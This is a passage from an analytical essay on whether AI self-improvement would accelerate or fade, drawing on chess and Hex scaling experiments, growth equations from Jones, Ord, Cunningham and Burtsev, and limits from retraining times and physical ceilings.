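Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of the progress in both chess and Go, though the chess estimates are very noisy. Hippke tested software's contribution directly in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), calculating that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 486 PC from 1994. Three years later, Deep Blue still needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to match him. When Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021 with better speed measurements, the date moved to 1997, still nine years before PCs reached Kasparov's level with the software of their own time. He estimates that the better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

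The advantage was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program can do much. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware. As with the transformer, a better design may help only on a powerful enough machine.

Hippke also tried the reverse experiment, running an old program on modern hardware. Rebel 6, from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. He then compared two versions closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over the same eight years, affordable processors became about eight times as fast.

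So algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rose by about 54% a year in this case, while hardware speed rose by 30%. The gap was 379 points on the independent rating list and 631 points in Stockfish's own tests. Running Stockfish 3 on eight times the compute closed 189 points, which is half of the first figure or 30% of the second. Hippke concludes that better algorithms explain the remaining 50–70% of the progress. He tested only very fast games, and that share could be different with more thinking time.

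Both versions were far stronger than any human, yet human programmers made the program 32 times as efficient in eight years. Designers can therefore keep improving a system that outperforms them at its task, at least when they can easily measure whether a change has helped. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written rules for judging positions and relied on a neural network instead. Later versions kept improving, and by its developers' figures version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality.

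### Training against search in Hex

Hippke's experiments gave a finished program more computing time during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied the training as well. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits the experiment because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules, and because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

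Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. For each compute budget, he recorded how well the best network played. Once networks played better than randomly, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or about 150 per doubling. The gains continued at this rate until the networks played perfectly, and then stopped. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

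In chess, by contrast, the value of a doubling fell by a factor of nine. This may partly reflect differences between the experiments as well as the games. Jones let the network grow and train for longer as the budget rose, whereas Hippke used the same program throughout. When Jones took a finished network and only let it search further ahead, its gains flattened too. The steep decline in Hippke's table therefore shows the returns to letting a fixed program search for longer. It may understate the gains when a developer uses the extra compute to train a better program.

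Jones also measured how much search compute could be replaced by more training. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15, until the search examined only a single position. He had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation for why search can substitute for training is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might face.

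A network with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. Perhaps a stronger Hex player is better only because it has more strategies to pick from, though Jones says the similar win rates may be a coincidence. He also looked for sudden jumps in performance that might mark a key insight and found none, but he warns that this could be specific to games with rules as simple as Hex's.

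### How far the comparison with AI research goes

Chess programmers can quickly find out whether a change has made a program stronger. Stockfish's developers test changes over thousands of fast games on volunteers' computers, and Jones could train a network to perfect play on the 9 × 9 board in under three hours on one graphics card. AI researchers, by contrast, may wait weeks for a training run and then disagree about whether the benchmark measures anything useful. Where feedback is that slow or unreliable, a superintelligent designer would probably improve its successors more slowly than the chess record suggests.

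The ceiling on performance in these games has the opposite effect. In Hex, gains stopped once play was perfect, and in chess, draws hold down the ratings of the best engines. If AI research has a similar limit, we have no reason to think it is just above the human level. Diminishing returns among the best chess engines are therefore weak evidence that returns will diminish in AI research.

Ratings also don't measure how much power a stronger mind would have outside the game. One reader of Hippke's work wanted the experiments repeated with the stronger engine starting a few pieces down, to find out how large a disadvantage extra intelligence can overcome. That test would be more relevant if a superintelligence had to compete against people who started with more resources.

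The largest difference is that a game program doesn't improve its designer. Stockfish can beat all its programmers without making them better at programming. The steady gain of 50 points a year depended on people's ideas and faster chips. It is evidence that outside effort still improves play well past the human level, but not that progress would continue without that effort.

Language models have begun to do some of the work of designing game-playing programs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to look for algorithms that can play many different games. On a 13 × 13 Hex board, a search program guided by an evolved rule of thumb won every game against one guided by a trained neural network, but it was much weaker than networks that specialise in Hex. The feedback loop is still incomplete, because better Hex play does not improve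 the language model that designs the players.

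## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

An AI system that does AI research helps build its own successor, so each improvement affects how quickly the next one arrives. A more capable system finds improvements sooner, but the remaining improvements are harder to find because the easy ones have already been made. Growth speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is.

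### Investing thought to get more thought

Yudkowsky treats this as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system uses mental work to get more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He illustrates the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction couldn't sustain itself if *k* was below 1, and it grew exponentially if *k* was above 1. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

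Yudkowsky describes three positions on the equivalent number for AI. One is an intelligence "fizzle", in which *k* is below 1 because most computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain. If 1,000 units of work bring 6.9 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding those 6.9 units to the next round of work raises the return by only about 0.1%, and later rounds add almost nothing.

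In an intelligence "combustion", *k* is just above 1. On this view, which Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson, machines that join the world economy should raise its growth rate gradually, because the economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover and it has grown roughly exponentially.

He expects the "explosion", with *k* far above 1. He thinks the economy is a poor guide because people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science and computers to give themselves faster neurons or better neural circuitry. An AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself. People lack this feedback loop, but that difference doesn't establish how strong the loop would be. If an AI system got only logarithmic returns from rewriting its own algorithms, the ability to rewrite them would hardly help.

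Chalmers addressed the same question with his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent machines are proportionately better designers. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he still found the thesis plausible because a 10% gain in ability might lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Chalmers regarded the difference in their design ability as relatively small. As a fallback, he argued that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

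### Why Thorstad expects growth to fade

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Even if returns were high then, we can still expect them to fall. He adds that the example is about skill at designing computers, which is different from intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to do what he did. Both points seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct evidence.

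Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as the easier problems are solved, much as fishing gets harder in a pond that is never restocked. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research also gets harder because there is more knowledge to master, and Thorstad accepts that AI systems would be better at this than people. But he thinks the main cause is the difficulty of the remaining problems, which AI researchers would face too.

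He also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Besides the objection that exponentially better hardware brings linear gains, he argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process and that physical limits will eventually slow it.

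A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), gives a more technical version of the sceptical case. AI systems that train on their own output without an outside signal tend to get worse, a shortage of compute may prevent super-exponential growth, and current systems lack research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on. According to the survey, none of these results limits how much AI developers could gain from bounded self-improvement with people directing it.

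The forum post *rebooting the singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought, replies to such critics. It separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. It defends the strong version with evidence about growth in machine learning and a mathematical model. A model is needed because Thorstad's fishing argument shows only that improvements get harder to find, not that the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' ability.

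### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995, for technology in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises. *L* is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ is again the stepping-on-toes exponent, and β, the fishing-out exponent, determines how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises.

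Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth slows. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves every time efficiency quadruples. People have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers. To keep growth steady, *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of researchers. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. Steady exponential growth in the past is therefore compatible with any value of *r*, and we can't work out *r* without knowing how fast the research effort grew.

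Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If *K* is the compute that runs them and *A* is the amount of research work that each unit of compute produces, then *L* = *K* × *A*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = δ × *K*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

With *K* fixed, the sign of λ − β determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement. If the two are equal, growth is exactly exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. This is because *r* measures how much efficiency eventually rises when research labour doubles. When *r* is above 1, doubling the labour eventually more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the labour.

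Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of *A* in the equation for d*A*/d*t*. Both versions of *r* have a threshold of 1, but their values can differ. When λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.25, whereas λ/β is 1.5.

### Ten doublings

The table takes β as 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024.

| λ | *r* | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Total for ten |
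|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 12 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 57 | 295 |

In the top row, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, so all future doublings together take only about 75 months. The singularity comes at the end of that period, about 13 months after the tenth doubling. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

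The fading case still reaches a thousandfold gain in under 25 years, and it has no upper limit. Sequences like the one Chalmers described, in which each gain is half the last, do have a limit. In the version in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the system never exceeds double its original intelligence. That requires returns to fall much more steeply than they do in the bottom row. The fading case also differs from Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, because with an *r* below 1 progress continues but takes longer and longer.

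In the model, when *r* is exactly 1, AI researchers achieve the same percentage improvement in every period of fixed length, which is Chalmers's proportionality thesis with a constant generation time. When *r* is below 1, each system can still make a successor that is 10% better, but it needs more time than its predecessor did. Machines could then still leave us far behind, as Good argued, but without the explosion he predicted.

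*r* determines whether growth accelerates, but how strongly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.15 and β were 0.1, *r* would again be 1.5, but ten doublings would take 103 months instead of 62. Adding compute speeds up growth but doesn't stop it from fading. Doubling *K* at the start would cut the 62 months in the top row to 37 and the 295 months in the bottom row to 248, but growth in the bottom row would still slow over time.

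### How much diminishing returns rule out

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models an AI system's rate of improvement as the quality-weighted effort put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for a further unit of intelligence. He gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. In Jones's equation this amounts to λ = 1 and β = 0, so a 10% improvement never becomes harder to find. Bostrom based this assumption on computing capacity, which had doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

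Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor companies kept up Moore's law only because the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. This is good evidence that β is not zero. But an 18-fold rise is just over four doublings of effort, and capacity doubled about 21 times over the same period. Dividing the doublings of capacity by the doublings of effort gives an *r* of about 5, well above the threshold.

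If the researchers had themselves run on those chips, and their output had risen in proportion to chip capacity, they would have had vastly more effort available than they needed to keep up the pace of progress. A 14% rise in output with each doubling of capacity would have been enough. So this example of ideas getting harder to find is compatible with strong acceleration.

The example doesn't show that AI research has an *r* of 5. Chip development also needs increasingly expensive factories, which better engineers don't supply, and published estimates for software are much closer to 1. The example also makes Thorstad's objection about linear gains more important. If researchers' output rose only with the logarithm of chip capacity, each doubling of capacity would eventually raise output by less than 14%, and growth would fade.

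### What counts as research labour

Setting *L* equal to *K* × *A* assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research labour. A critic in the discussion of *rebooting the singularity* objected that two copies of an AI system don't bring the different ideas and training that two people would. The post's author replied that a company hiring more and more people has to accept less able ones, whereas every copy of an imaginary engineer called Ava would be as good as the first, and copies could retrain. The critic agreed that a few more Avas might raise output in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by them to have all her blind spots.

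In the model, this is a disagreement about λ. Trammell suspects that λ falls as the team gets larger. If so, growth could speed up at first and fade later, even if β stayed constant.

The equation also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI cautions that if research needs experiment compute as well as thinking, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute each experiment needs, the model overstates the case for acceleration. If λ is 0.75 and research labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling labour alone counts for only half as much, so its exponent is 0.375. With β at 0.5, the effective value of *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and growth fades instead of accelerating. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for each experiment at the same rate as the compute needed to run each AI researcher, the full 0.75 would apply again. Acceleration can therefore depend on whether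 better algorithms let a researcher learn the same thing from a smaller training run.

### Multiplying along the loop

Cunningham and colleagues replace Jones's constant exponents with a more general rule. They draw AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to the quantities it affects. Every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a 1% change in the input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If efficiency affects its own rate of improvement through several loops, their strengths add up, and the acceleration is self-sustaining when the total exceeds 1.

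In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress by two routes. In the direct route, existing algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, with a strength of 1 − β in Jones's equation. In the indirect route, higher efficiency raises capability, *Q*, and more capable systems find improvements faster. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability makes research 1.2% faster. The indirect route then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the direct route has a strength of 0.5, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates because the total is above 1.

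Multiplying the elasticities also avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit. Rescaling *Q* changes both elasticities, but the changes cancel out when multiplied, so the strength of the loop is the same whichever index researchers use.

The loop's strength is a product of factors, so one small factor can keep it weak. If better models hardly speed up research, because people still have to do some of the work or because there aren't enough chips for experiments, even excellent algorithms strengthen the loop only a little. From a tentative calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

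### Growth spurts

Elasticities can also change as AI systems improve, so a loop that is above the threshold now may later fall below it. Thorstad's bottleneck argument, which relies on the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, is an example. Applying it to the top row of the table shows how much a bottleneck could matter. Suppose that AI systems do nine tenths of the research and get faster in proportion to *A*, while people do the last tenth at a constant speed. At first, a 1% gain in AI speed makes research 0.9% faster. By the time the AI systems are nine times as fast, the same gain makes research only 0.5% faster. When λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, AI progress accelerates only while a 1% gain in AI speed makes research more than two thirds of a per cent faster, which is true until the systems are 4.5 times as fast as at the start. The growth rate then peaks at just 16% above its initial level and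 starts to fall.

This calculation assumes that AI never learns to do the last tenth. If developers keep automating what remains, each advance could set off another spurt. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck is enough to stop the acceleration, but only if the AI systems can't remove it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of progress because AI is likely to help more with some parts of the work than with others. For instance, checking whether a program runs a model faster takes far fewer resources than finding out whether a new architecture is better. Some of the easily checked work also has little room left for improvement. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better software can at most double that speed.

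Acceleration could also be narrow. In another of Cunningham and colleagues' models, the abilities that improve algorithms are separate from the broad abilities that matter to the economy, and only the first kind feeds back into AI research. Algorithms might then improve faster and faster while progress in medicine or management does not speed up, for example because data on those subjects is scarce. Chalmers raised this possibility when he asked whether other abilities would keep up with one that increases itself. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense needs both strong enough feedback within AI research and a strong enough link from algorithm design to other abilities.

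### Fast progress below the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold by borrowing from epidemiology. He defines a reproduction number for AI progress as the amount by which a small gain in capability speeds up later research, divided by the amount by which it makes further progress harder. In Jones's equation these two amounts are λ and β, so the reproduction number is *r*.

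Burtsev then multiplies the gain by the fraction that survives the development process. AI-written research can fail its evaluation, be unsafe to run or never make it into the next model. If only 60% of the gain survives, an *r* of 1.5 falls to 0.9, and growth fades. The fraction can be high even when people are heavily involved, as long as they check AI contributions and put them to use efficiently.

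In Burtsev's model, progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. A developer with a huge budget can improve its systems very quickly while staying below the threshold, and a developer that has just crossed it may see almost no change. In the table, the second doubling takes about ten months in the accelerating case and about 14 in the fading one. A change in spending could easily produce or hide that difference, so a steep line on a benchmark is poor evidence that AI development has crossed the threshold.

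### Loops through rivals, chips and revenue

A developer can be below the threshold on its own while the industry is above it. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.5 units from every unit of improvement at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. If both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.6 units from its own work and 0.5 from the other's, a total of 1.1, so the improvements grow from one cycle to the next. But if only one laboratory learned from the other, both would stay below the threshold.

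The same mathematics applies to different technologies. Better AI could help to design better chips, and better chips could speed up AI research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such networks, including loops through the wider economy, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to extend their condition for acceleration. More capable AI raises economic output, some of the extra output pays for more computing power and data, and these make AI more capable. The condition adds up three contributions:

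software loop + loops through training compute and data + loops through research compute > 1.

In the earlier case, the need for experiments reduced *r* to 0.75. The economic loops can be added to that case by assuming that capability rises in proportion to effective compute and that spending on compute rises in proportion to output, and by leaving out data. If output rises by *y*% when capability rises by 1%, the loop through training compute adds *y*. The loop through research compute, which pays for more AI researchers and more experiments, adds 1.5*y*. The total is 0.75 + 2.5*y*, which is above 1 whenever *y* is above 0.1, so even a fairly weak effect on the economy could turn fading growth into accelerating growth. These exponents are only illustrative, and Cunningham and colleagues don't calibrate this version, which would require estimates of five more elasticities.

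"Output" can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that the loop is already happening at the company level, since better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. A company can grow this way without noticeably affecting GDP, as long as its purchases don't raise chip prices. For the world as a whole, the loop also requires building new factories and power plants, so it would run more slowly than the software loop.

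Growth could accelerate without better algorithms if a 1% rise in capability raised output by more than 1%. Under the same assumptions, the loop through training compute would then exceed the threshold by itself. At smaller values of *y*, acceleration requires both more computing power and better algorithms. At the threshold in the example, the software loop supplies three quarters of the required strength, and buying more computing power supplies the rest.

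## How fast could growth become, and what would end it?

In the power-law model, if growth keeps accelerating, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens whenever λ exceeds β, even by 0.01. Only a few real measures can become infinite without causing a problem, so for the rest, one of the model's assumptions must fail before that date. How fast AI could improve after superintelligence depends largely on which assumption fails and how soon.

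### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started with computing costs that halve every four years and made two assumptions. The first is that spending on AI systems adds to the community of computer scientists, and adds more when a dollar buys more computing. The second is that the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of that community, so once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs halve every two years. This model is less tidy than the four-year timetable of ever faster doublings that later writers usually credit to him.

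In Solomonoff's model, cutting the budget delays the singularity, but the wait grows much more slowly than the budget shrinks. If a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community has, he calculates that capacity becomes infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Any budget above zero eventually leads to a singularity, because the model assumes that research never gets harder.

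Solomonoff wrote that when equations give an infinite result, they have usually stopped being valid. For the 11-year case, he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He thought the most doubtful assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially, because past declines had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

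In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. These assumptions lead to a singularity, but Moravec thought the first was too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He then tried weaker feedback. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, for instance because computers become both faster and more numerous, there is again a singularity, which Moravec had not expected from such mild feedback.

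In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) examined which growth rates lead to a singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, the singularity comes at time 1. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2 it comes at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100. It comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but it occurs for any exponent above 1. Moravec then replaced the exponent with a logarithm, so that a quantity *x* grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*). This gave a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, with no singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets brought the singularity back.

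Ruling out a singularity doesn't rule out very fast growth, because a double exponential can be far faster than singular growth for a long time. By time 5, Moravec's singular curve with an exponent of 1.01 has grown about 170-fold, while his double exponential has grown by a factor of about 10⁶⁴. The singular curve overtakes the double exponential only shortly before time 100.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic formula. According to Ord, he thought double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data, and he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". The world's finiteness is a good reason to expect every singular formula to break down eventually, but not to prefer the logarithmic formula at the levels AI might reach.

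### How Ord tests a formula for a singularity

Ord lets *A* stand for any measure of an AI system's capability or efficiency, and supposes that its rate of improvement depends on its present level:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*).

Growth is super-exponential if the proportional rate, *f*(*A*)/*A*, eventually exceeds every constant. To find out whether there is also a singularity, Ord adds up the time that the climb takes. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity takes

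*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞.

If the integral is finite and *f* stays above zero all the way up, *A* has a singularity at that time. If the integral is infinite, *A* is finite at every date.

If *A* grows at the rate *f*(*A*) = *A*² and starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so *A* becomes infinite after one unit. If instead *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, using natural logarithms and starting at 2, the first three doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units. Growth is still faster than exponential, but the sum of the doubling times has no limit, so *A* never becomes infinite in finite time. It reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ after 6.9 units and 2 to the power of a million after 13.8.

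Economists might think growth is unlikely to follow a formula in the narrow gap between *A* and *A*^1.01, but Ord argues that the gap looks so narrow partly because they started with power laws. In *A* log *A*, the two factors could have different causes. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, for example, each might contribute in proportion to log *A* because colleagues' discoveries help a little, which would make the total proportional to *A* log *A*. Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this zone. He says this argument alone would have been little more than an interesting footnote.

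### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

An improvement has to go through a cycle of design, training and testing before it can speed up the search for the next one. Ord calls the length of that cycle the generation time. Differential equations leave out this delay, so in them each improvement speeds up the search immediately.

Suppose that every AI system takes exactly three months to build its successor, and that each successor's capability is the square of its maker's. If capability starts at 10, it reaches 10¹⁶ after one year, 10²⁵⁶ after two, and a number with about 1.1 trillion digits after ten. That number is still finite, because only 40 generations fit into ten years and each makes a finite gain. Larger finite gains per generation would not change this.

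The *doubling* time in this example does shrink towards zero. Capability doubles about every three and a half days in the last quarter of the first year, and every five hours in the last quarter of the second. A forecaster who extrapolated from those doubling times might predict a singularity, which the fixed generation time makes impossible.

Now suppose that each system adds just one point to its maker's capability, but the generations take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, halving every time. They add up to six months, so infinitely many generations fit before that date and capability passes every finite level. Ord's theorem generalises the two examples. *A* has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

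- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains add up to more than any finite total.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't make capability infinite. If the second fails, capability has an upper limit however many generations there are. If both hold, infinitely many generations finish before a fixed date, and their combined gains take capability past every level. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other, as the cases below illustrate. In each case, the first generation takes three months.

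| Generation times | Gain in each generation | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Capability is squared | No |
| Divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | Capability *A* is multiplied by 2^*A* | No |
| Halved each time | 1 point | Yes, after six months |
| Halved each time | 1 point, then ½, then ¼ and so on | No, capability never gains more than 2 points |
| Divided by 1, 2^1.01, 3^1.01 and so on | 1 point, then ½, then ⅓ and so on | Yes, after about 25 years |

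The second and last rows are close to examples Ord gives. A tiny difference in how fast the generations shorten matters more than an enormous difference in how much each one achieves.

The third row also shows how physically unrealistic the first condition is. By the fiftieth generation, capability would have risen from 10 to 60, and that generation would have to design, train and test its successor in 14 billionths of a second. Light travels about four metres in that time, so a signal couldn't cross a data centre. Sandberg (2018) reviewed how far technology can be sped up and found that processing is still far from its physical speed limits, whereas communication and sensing have already reached theirs.

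AI research doesn't come in neat generations, since developers improve their tools while a model is training and release small updates all the time. Ord therefore also considers a continuous version, in which the present rate of improvement depends on capability at some earlier time. With a fixed delay, growth can still be super-exponential but never singular. The theorem therefore holds without neat generations, as long as there is some delay that can't shrink towards zero.

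### How short could a generation get?

AI development involves many feedback loops, which take from seconds to decades in Ord's examples. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. A better pre-training method takes months to produce a benefit. A successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, might take decades. Ord gives these times as illustrations and didn't measure them, so the chip figure in particular could be too long for a superintelligence.

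The slower loops wouldn't matter if the fastest one, in which a fixed model redesigns its own scaffold, were enough by itself. Ord thinks this loop would soon run out of improvements, because a better scaffold can do only so much for a fixed model. This seems right for scaffolds, but it is a judgement, and critics could reasonably doubt that the same limit applies to the loops in between. Fine-tuning an existing model, for example, takes much less time than training a new one, and nobody knows how far a superintelligent system could improve itself that way.

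The delay that researchers have studied most directly is the time it takes to train each new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author, Tom Davidson, describes as rough, starts from the roughly three months it then took to train a leading model. Suppose that, without retraining, the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of efficiency. With retraining, training time also has to halve for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. The developer can halve it with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model on half the compute instead of a better model on the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

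The same extra doubling matters more when acceleration is fast. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the number of efficiency doublings needed from one to two.

Forethought also ran a simple simulation that begins when AI has just taken over AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the compute goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table gives the months until the simulation reaches infinity, which Forethought uses only as a marker for the end of the explosion.

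| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The slowdown is larger than 20% because training runs still take a month or more at the start, when research is already moving ten times faster. If automation arrived gradually, developers would probably have shortened their training runs by then. The simple calculation may overstate the delay in one respect, since it assumes that research stops while a model trains.

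Forethought concludes that retraining would slow acceleration without stopping it, and Ord concludes that the generation time eventually reaches a floor. Both can be right if the floor is far away. Cutting a 100-day run to one hour takes a 2,400-fold gain in training efficiency, if the developer uses the entire gain for speed and can divide the work among enough chips. The second condition is harder to meet because of the serial depth that Trammell describes, which also limits how far developers can shorten a series of experiments.

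In Burtsev's model, the time an improvement takes to come back as faster research limits how fast a small lead in capability can grow. If the reproduction number is *R* and the delay is τ years, the lead can't grow at a rate above ln(*R*)/τ per year. With *R* at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 in each cycle, or 2.25 in a year. With a delay of three months, the limit is about a factor of 5 a year. A larger budget brings the developer closer to the limit, but only a shorter delay or stronger feedback (a higher *R*) raises it. Burtsev chose the six-month delay as a plausible value and did not estimate it from data.

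His limit still allows progress measured by cost to be faster than exponential. He measures capability by the logarithm of how much the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, so a lead that grows exponentially on that scale grows double-exponentially when measured by cost. As in Ord's analysis, the fixed delay prevents a singularity but allows very rapid growth.

### Ceilings on algorithms, hardware, data, energy and intelligence

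A floor on generation time limits how fast AI can improve, and a ceiling limits how good it can get. The usual example of a ceiling is logistic growth, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. If *k* is the initial growth rate and *M* is the ceiling, the growth rate at level *A* is

*k*(1 − *A*/*M*).

When capability is at 1% of its ceiling, it still grows 99% as fast as it would without one. If capability would otherwise double every month, it takes less than seven months to get from 1% of the ceiling to half of it, so there might be very little warning before growth slows.

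The power-law model has no ceiling, even when growth fades. Ord considers the missing ceiling a by-product of the formula, and a slightly more flexible equation can easily produce a plateau. He distinguishes several kinds of limit, some of which a superintelligence could overcome.

Two of the limits apply only to a particular technology. Even the best possible silicon chip may do far less computing than physics allows, and even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other design on the same hardware. A superintelligence might get past these limits by inventing a different kind of chip or algorithm. In Burtsev's model, such a ceiling is the limit of one research paradigm. As capability approaches it, improvements become so hard to find that the reproduction number falls towards zero, however strong the feedback was at first. A breakthrough raises the ceiling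 and can start growth accelerating again, so there could be several bursts separated by slow periods. A new chip technology would take longer to exploit than a new algorithm because it requires building factories.

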